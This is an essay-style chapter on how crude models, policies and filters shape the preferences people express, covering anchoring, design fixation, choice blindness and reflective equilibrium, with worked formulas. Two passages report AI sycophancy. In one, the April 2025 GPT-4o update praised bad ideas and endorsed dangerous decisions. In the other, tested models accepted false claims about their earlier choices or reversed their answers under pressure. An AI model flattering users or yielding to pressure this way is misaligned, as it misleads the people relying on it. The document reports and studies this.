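### ChatGPT's flattery

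Oregon and Boston withdrew their formulas before they took effect, but OpenAI put its formula into use. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Within days, users were posting examples of the new version praising terrible ideas and endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

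In its public explanation, OpenAI said the ratings had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery, because people sometimes reward agreement. Its automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI had already published rules against flattery for its models, so the reaction did not reveal a new value. It did change the company's rules for releasing models. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. A probe can therefore expose a value that its builders have written down but do not measure.

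### Who gets heard

Four months later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and a different group of users complained that they missed the old model's warmth. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. A rule based on either wave of complaints alone would have left out what the other group wanted.

Each form of public input in Oregon also came from different people. About two-thirds of those at the community meetings worked in health care. The telephone survey reached ordinary residents, but few of them had the conditions they were rating. Disability organizations gave their views in letters to the federal government, two years after the draft. The roughly 120,000 uninsured people the state expected to enrol by the programme's fifth year had no existing cover to defend. In Boston, parents of small children clearly had much more reason to turn up than a teenager who would have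 gained an hour's sleep.

People who lose something specific tend to protest, unlike people who would gain something they have never had. Waiting longer won't correct this, because silence can mean that people are content or, as the earlier calculation of reporting rates showed, that nobody noticed. The forum's volunteers should put the same decisions to a random sample of residents and to the people the filter affects most, such as those whose posts it removes, and keep the two sets of answers separate. Oregon averaged its survey responses, which hid the difference between people who had lived with a condition and people who had only imagined it.

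### Harm, consent and second chances

Oregon's draft ranking decided nobody's treatment, so its mistakes embarrassed and delayed the state but did not harm patients. The final list did affect treatment. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) argued that critically ill poor people would be worse off, because the new law excused hospitals and doctors from treating emergencies that were not on the approved list. DiPrete and Coffman count about 1.5 million people who had gained coverage by 2007. Both claims may be right, since the people who lost a treatment need not be the ones who gained insurance. It is hard to justify learning from a live model's mistakes when the harm falls on one person and the better rule helps everybody else.

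Consent helps if the person who agrees is the person at risk. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed letting users volunteer to test new versions. But a resident who volunteers for a trial filter cannot consent on behalf of the teenager accused of theft in a post. Volunteers are also likely to be more patient and more interested in technology than other people, so relying on them makes it harder to know who is left out.

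Undoing a decision does not always undo its effects. OpenAI could restore the old model in days, but it could not reverse what someone had done on the flattering model's advice. The forum's volunteers can put back a warning about a drunk driver, but too late to help anyone who was on the road that evening. Before switching anything on, they should ask how quickly a mistake would come to light and whether reversing it then would still help. A moderator should confirm each decision on posts where reversing a mistake would come too late.

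A trial run without real effects avoids most of these problems. Although people may ignore mistakes they do not have to live with, Oregon's draft drew enough objections to end the formula before it affected anyone's care. The draft would have mattered if adopted, and anyone could understand that it ranked treating a tooth above treating an appendix. Boston could have sent each family a provisional start time, marked as a draft, and asked for objections before announcing a schedule. *Botender* used invented cases in the same way, to draw objections to chatbots before they went into service.

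Presenting a model as a draft may also keep it from being abandoned after the first public reaction. Oregon's Commission had issued a working list and was required by law to produce another. Boston announced a timetable for the following September, so parents had a single decision to fight and little reason to help improve it. The volunteers should therefore say from the start when residents will see a second filter.

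## How the crude model can shape what people want, and how to test for it

By the time residents see a second filter, the first may have changed what they ask for. This can happen in three ways:

- In anchoring, the model's output pulls people's answers towards it. Residents who have lived with a very strict limit on rudeness ask for a stricter one than they otherwise would.
- In fixation, people think only about the features the model happens to have. Residents who see a word list suggest more words, and nobody mentions private debt.
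- In adoption, people come to want something they never wanted before. Suppose the volunteers publish messages only twice a day, to save themselves effort. Residents get used to the quiet in between and ask to keep it.

With anchoring, the volunteers get a wrong figure, and with fixation they get an incomplete list. Adoption is the hardest to detect because the answer they get is sincere, even though the filter created the want it describes.

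### How far a number pulls an answer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They spun it, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result, and then asked for an estimate. Higher spins led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the result was random.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) applied the same trick to prices in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, such as wine and computer accessories, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top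 fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices and then try to be consistent. Someone might think an average wine is worth anything from $5 to $30. If she agrees to pay $25 for it, then to be consistent she has to value a better wine at more than $25, so her answers look orderly even though the first was arbitrary. Residents might likewise agree that accusations are worse than rudeness, but how strictly they want to treat either might depend on the first filter they saw.

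In a further experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. The average was 40 cents after the lower offer and 60 cents after the higher one, even though everyone had just heard the noise and knew what they were pricing.

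Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna and found a weaker effect. Prices were 29% higher with the higher offer, compared with 50% in the original, and that 29% difference could have been due to chance. They counted every answer above 100 cents as 101, as in the original study. Without that adjustment, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

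Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied that the new experiment was too imprecise to contradict the old one. Nearly half of its answers were 10 cents or less, so a low offer could not lower them much. Its results are compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

Reviews that pool many experiments find a large effect overall. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in Bologna. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions that involve a number, and found that anchors moved the decisions by 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group. But most anchoring research concerns estimates of facts. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on preferences as inconsistent. *Anchoring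 in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides), which reviews 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, notes that early studies found strong effects and later ones found weaker effects.

An anchor's effect seems to depend largely on whether the number looks meaningful. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is random, when people have money at stake or when researchers take steps to reduce the bias. In an Amsterdam experiment, 316 people rolled a die to set a price for a bottle of wine, said whether they would sell at that price, and then named their own price. High and low rolls led to almost the same valuations. A social security number is less obviously meaningless than a die roll, and about a third of the participants in a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson thought theirs was informative.

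A filter's setting looks more meaningful than either, because residents will assume the volunteers chose it for a reason. If the volunteers drew the setting by lot, they should tell residents.

An example can also pull people's answers toward it. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) reanalyses an experiment by Lee and Morewedge in which people read about a one-star or a five-star hotel in Miami, then said what they would pay for a different hotel. Those who read about the five-star hotel offered $101 more, with a standard error of $11. Living with a first filter could similarly affect how residents judge a second.

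The closest evidence about a filter comes from recommender systems. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments with television programmes and jokes. Participants saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, and their own ratings then moved towards it. The effect was roughly proportional to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which is another reason to label a crude model as crude. The same researchers warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the system then learns from these distorted ratings and forms a false picture of what people like.

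### Copying the example, flaws included

Fixation affects which ideas people think of, regardless of the numbers they give. David Jansson and Steven Smith named the problem in *Design Fixation* (1991). They gave engineers and engineering students design problems and showed some of them a deliberately flawed example. Those who saw it produced about as many designs as the others, but repeated more of its features, including the flaws. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without using a straw or mouthpiece. The example had both, and some people copied them despite the instructions.

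Generative AI does not seem to stop people from fixating on an example they have seen, though it can produce many alternatives. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example of a chatbot's avatar and asked them to sketch their own ideas. Some had an AI image generator, some had an image search and some had neither. Those with the image generator stayed closer to the example and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people working without help. One likely reason is that people have to tell an image generator what to draw, and they start from what they have just seen.

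Existing products can also shape what people want before a study begins. Popowski and colleagues note that most people explain social media feeds in terms of a few familiar features, such as popularity, topics and blocked keywords. They suspect that these features limit the feeds people can imagine, so their interviewer began by asking what the feed was for.

All of this evidence concerns people inventing something, whereas residents only have to object. Objecting to a flaw at least draws attention to it, and the practitioners who sketched classifiers out of concepts all went beyond their initial ideas. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who criticize one crude filter overlook concerns that another would have brought out. The volunteers could test this by showing half the residents a word list and the other half a filter that uses only each message's sender and time, then listing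 the subjects each group raises. If privacy comes up often in one group and never in the other, at least one filter is causing residents to overlook something.

### Defending a choice they never made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in people rating chatbot answers. Fifty people each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One person called an answer they had rejected "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet.

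The 91% figure overstates how many people adopted the new choice. Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) matched the swapped answer. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the person's original answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. Some people also noticed more than they let on, since nine never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Choice blindness is also a failure to remember a choice, so it is not direct evidence of how people react to errors. Each person chose before the swap, and only her explanation came after it. A resident who objects to a missing safety warning has the case in front of her, so she does not need to remember an earlier choice. But she may later agree when the volunteers tell her, "You wanted complaints about tradespeople removed," even though she had wanted them kept. To guard against this, the volunteers should show her the original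 post and her own words alongside any summary.

Wu also cites evidence that a swap can change later preferences. In earlier experiments, people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their choice tended to favour that face afterwards, and people who had defended reversed answers about politics changed how they intended to vote. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a related effect, in which people like an option more because they chose it. This occurs mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If the same holds for filters, they are most likely to shape what residents want on questions the residents had never considered, such as complaints written by a chatbot. These are also the questions on which the volunteers most need a probe.

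Volunteers who check only a trained model's accuracy might miss errors of this kind. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs of a large dataset, then trained reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed its preference in 11% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the easiest ones.

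Asking a language model to stand in for residents doesn't avoid this problem either. When Wu politely and falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer, most corrected the mistake. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time if its earlier reply had given only a choice, compared with 1.5% if it had also given reasons. When told to reconsider because the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time.

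### Separating the pull from the value

Anchoring is the easiest of the three effects to measure. A simple model treats each answer as a mixture:

report = (1 − a) × value + a × setting shown

Here a is the strength of the pull. If a is 0, people ignore the setting they saw, and if a is 1, they repeat it. Suppose the volunteers randomly divide residents into two groups and ask everyone for the best rudeness limit on a scale from 0 to 100. One group has seen a filter set at 20 and answers 44 on average. The other has seen one set at 80 and answers 56:

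44 = (1 − a) × value + 20a

56 = (1 − a) × value + 80a

Subtracting one line from the other gives 12 = 60a, so a is 0.2. The first line then becomes 44 = 0.8 × value + 4, so the value is 50.

The volunteers could not have worked this out from the filter set at 20 alone. An average answer of 44 could come from a value of 44 with no pull, a value of 50 with a pull of 0.2, or a value of 60 with a pull of 0.4. Asking more residents about the same filter would make the average more precise, but it would not show which of these combinations is right.

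The two settings should be far apart, on either side of the likely answer. Suppose each group has 50 residents and their answers have a standard deviation of 15. The difference of 12 between the groups' average answers is then uncertain by about 6 either way, so a could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. This hardly affects the estimated value, which comes out at 50 whatever a is, because the settings and the answers both average 50. If the volunteers had used settings of 20 and 40 instead, the average answers would have been 44 and 48. With the same uncertainty, a could be anything from −0.1 to 0.5, and the value anything from about 45 to 62.

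Two groups can always produce an answer, even if the formula is wrong, since there are two equations and two unknowns. A third group who see no filter provides a check, because their average should equal the calculated value. Both noise experiments had such a group, so the formula can be applied to them (prices in US cents for the original and euro cents for Bologna):

| | After a 10-cent offer | After a 50-cent offer | Calculated a | Calculated value | Actual price with no offer |
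|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 39.8 | 59.6 | 0.49 | 69 | 43.9 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 19.6 | 25.2 | 0.14 | 21 | 22.8 |

The formula fits the Bologna results well, though the effect there may be due to chance. It fails on the original results, where people asked for 44 cents after hearing no offer and 60 cents after hearing the higher offer of 50 cents, because no mixture of 44 and 50 can produce 60. Perhaps people took the 50-cent offer as a sign that they could ask for more. If the volunteers find a mismatch like this, they should rely on the group who saw no filter and treat *a* as a rough description.

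An average can also hide large differences in how people respond. If four-fifths of the residents in each group ignored the filter and one-fifth copied its setting exactly, the group averages would still be 44 and 56. In *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022), a study of what people consider fair pay, answers split into separate clusters when the anchor was unrealistic. The volunteers should therefore look at the spread of answers as well as the average. They should not try to calculate *a* for each resident, because according to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, nobody can yet measure it reliably for one person.

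### When there is no value to recover

The formula assumes that residents had a preferred limit before they saw any filter, but it produces a number even if they had none. Suppose residents with no opinion start from the middle of the scale and move a fifth of the way towards the setting they saw. The groups who saw a filter will answer 44 and 56, and the volunteers will calculate a value of 50, which is only the midpoint of the scale and not a limit anyone wanted. The group who saw no filter would not expose the mistake, because they would also answer 50. Changing the scale might expose it. If the volunteers rescore the same messages so that the old 50 becomes 30, residents with a settled view should now answer 30, while those who start from the middle will still answer 50.

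The formula also cannot show whether the filter changed residents' answers or the preference behind them. A second round can help. The volunteers set each group's filter to its own average answer, 44 or 56, and ask again after people have used it:

| | Limit group 1 wants | Limit group 2 wants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| Second round, if only the answers moved | 48.8 | 51.2 | 2.4 |
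| Second round, if the preferences moved | 44 | 56 | 12 |

If residents still privately want 50, each new filter is closer to what they want and so pulls their answers less. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size in every round, and the method corrects itself. But if living with the first filter moved their preference a fifth of the way towards it, each group now has the filter it wants and sees no reason to change. The two groups would then disagree only because of a random draw.

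If the gap between the groups persists, it may mean that people have adopted the model's values, but it could also mean that they remember their first answers and are repeating them. A shrinking gap can also mislead if the groups talk to each other. In the Amsterdam wine experiment, people's valuations moved closer together after they traded with one another. The volunteers should therefore collect the second answers before residents discuss them.

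### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Recording people's views before they see anything takes little effort and gives the volunteers something to compare with later answers. Popowski and colleagues did this before their interviews. But the record will not include a tacit value, because the resident could not state it. If private debt appears only on her second list, the filter may have reminded her of an old concern or given her a new one. The volunteers can ask whether it has ever mattered to her before. If she once complained about a list of debtors on the noticeboard in the hall, she did not get the idea from the filter.

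Writing down a view might also make people cling to it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) examined this in a trial where 108 researchers reviewed a scientific paper. Some scored a flawed version first, then revised their scores after seeing the corrected one. Their final scores did not differ significantly from those of researchers who had seen only the corrected version. This is mildly reassuring, both about having people write down their views and about showing them a crude model first. However, the reviewers could see that the flaw was gone, whereas residents may have no such sign that a limit is right.

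Randomizing which model people see is the best way to detect anchoring and the only one of these precautions that measures its size, but it does not remove anchoring from anyone's answer. Collective criticism already draws its settings at random, so the volunteers get this protection if they use it. Randomizing between models that err in opposite directions helps further, because their effects roughly cancel in the average. It does not reduce fixation if the models share the same features. For example, a strict word list and a lenient one both encourage residents to think about words.

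People criticize a design more readily when they see it alongside others. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi and colleagues tested paper prototypes of a home heating control. People who saw a single design rated it higher and were more reluctant to find fault than people who saw it with two others. But people who saw three designs did not make more useful suggestions for improvement. If the volunteers showed residents three filters instead of one, they could expect residents to object more readily, but not to suggest a better filter.

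Making several designs before getting feedback seems to help designers too. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow and colleagues, 2010), 33 people designed web advertisements for a magazine. Half received feedback on several drafts at a time and half on one at a time, but everyone made the same number of drafts. The first group produced more varied designs, and their final advertisements attracted more clicks. For the forum, this is evidence about the volunteers' fixation rather than the residents', but volunteers who have spent a month on a word list need help with it too.

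Comparing options can change people's judgement as well as sharpen it. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Christopher Hsee and others about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other 5,000, but the second had a conviction for drink-driving. People preferred the candidate without the conviction when they judged the two separately, but those who saw them side by side preferred the one who would bring more jobs, because they could now tell that 1,000 was not many. Neither preference is clearly the true one. If residents will live with only one filter, the volunteers should also ask some of them to judge it alone.

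Waiting before asking again can remove short-lived influences, such as the shifts that Simon and colleagues found, but others last longer. Yoon and Fong reported in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019) that time alone does not reliably undo anchoring. Ariely and colleagues found that further experience of the noise did not weaken it either. A delay helps least if the filter stays on, because residents keep seeing its decisions every day. The volunteers should switch it off for the interval, or ask people who saw only a list of its decisions.

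### Whether a preference formed this way is a distortion

People disagree about whether the result is spoiled if these checks show that the filter changed what residents want. Slovic's comparison of survey designers to architects suggests that helping people build a preference can be legitimate, but designers can still do it badly.

Ghafouri and colleagues are among the more suspicious of people's ratings. One person in a dataset they examined rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor the highest possible score for harm and a reworded version the lowest. They would discard ratings of a greeting and treat constructed preferences as weak evidence. But if someone prefers one answer to another in 75% of contexts, they think this may well be worth learning from.

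The best argument against excluding inconsistent raters comes from Ghafouri and colleagues' own results. Consistent raters judged messages more harmful than inconsistent raters did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. If the volunteers ignored the inconsistent raters, they would probably end up with a stricter filter, and it is not obvious why people who have made up their minds should decide for those who have not. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such exclusions improve the resulting models. Consistency also doesn't show where an opinion came from. The students whose social security numbers influenced their wine prices still gave orderly answers, and a resident can consistently express an opinion she acquired from the filter last month.

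Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical method for forming views that a person need not have held beforehand. She adjusts her principles and her judgements of particular cases until they agree. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in 1955, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A resident might start with the principle that the forum should remove accusations against named people. She then sees the filter remove a warning about a builder who has taken deposits from six households and disappeared, and she thinks it should have stayed. She could give up that judgement, or she could change the principle to allow accusations that several people support with evidence. If she changes the principle, she also has to apply it to the teenager and the bicycle. If three neighbours say they saw him take it and she still wants the post removed,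 she has to decide whether his age matters.

On this account, a crude model is useful because it produces awkward cases. A view that a person first forms in response to it may be as much her own as any other, if it survives the adjustments.

Richard Brandt and other critics have objected that making beliefs consistent does not make them right. A resident who begins with prejudices may end up with consistent prejudices, and the wine prices show that consistent answers can still rest on an accident. Norman Daniels and other defenders reply that she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, a method they call wide reflective equilibrium. The volunteers can approximate this by starting two groups of residents with opposite filters and having them discuss each other's rules. If both groups arrive at the same exception for the builder, the starting filter probably did not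 determine it. If they still disagree, the discussion may show why, but the volunteers cannot present either rule as simply what residents wanted.

Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that any system people use for long will change what they want, so designers should decide which changes are acceptable and set limits. They propose five conditions. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, leave them regretting what happened, shift their preferences too far, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When their preferences are unclear, it should keep their options open.

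The limit on shifting preferences is the one the volunteers could most easily test. It compares people who use the system with a baseline, such as people who do not use it. At each time t, the influence is the distance between the two groups' average preferences:

Δ(t) = distance(average with the filter, average without it)

The designer limits both the total of these distances over time and the size of each one. Suppose the average preferred rudeness limits over four weeks are:

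| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 50 | 53 | 55 | 56 |
| Without it | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Distance | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The total is 12. If the volunteers had set a limit of 10 on the total and 5 on any single distance, the filter would have exceeded the limit on the total in week 4. But the measure uses averages, so it would show no change if half the residents became 20 points stricter and the other half 20 points more lenient.

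Choosing which changes to allow is harder. Kanwal and Tran test for regret by asking whether a person endorses what happened once it is over. But a resident whose views have shifted to favor the filter's choices will endorse what happened, and the more completely her views have changed, the more sincerely she will endorse it. The limit on influence guards against this, but it also protects the views she started with, good or bad. If she first wanted the forum to remove posts in foreign languages, and changed her mind after reading a few that the filter had let through, the measure counts that change as influence to be limited. Kanwal and Tran accept that their conditions do not settle such cases, and that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. They hope that writing the conditions down will at least let people debate those decisions.

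They also propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence. Residents who spend ten minutes with a list of last month's posts need little protection. But a filter that decides what neighbours read for three years will shape their idea of a normal forum, and by then the volunteers will have no residents left who have never lived with it.
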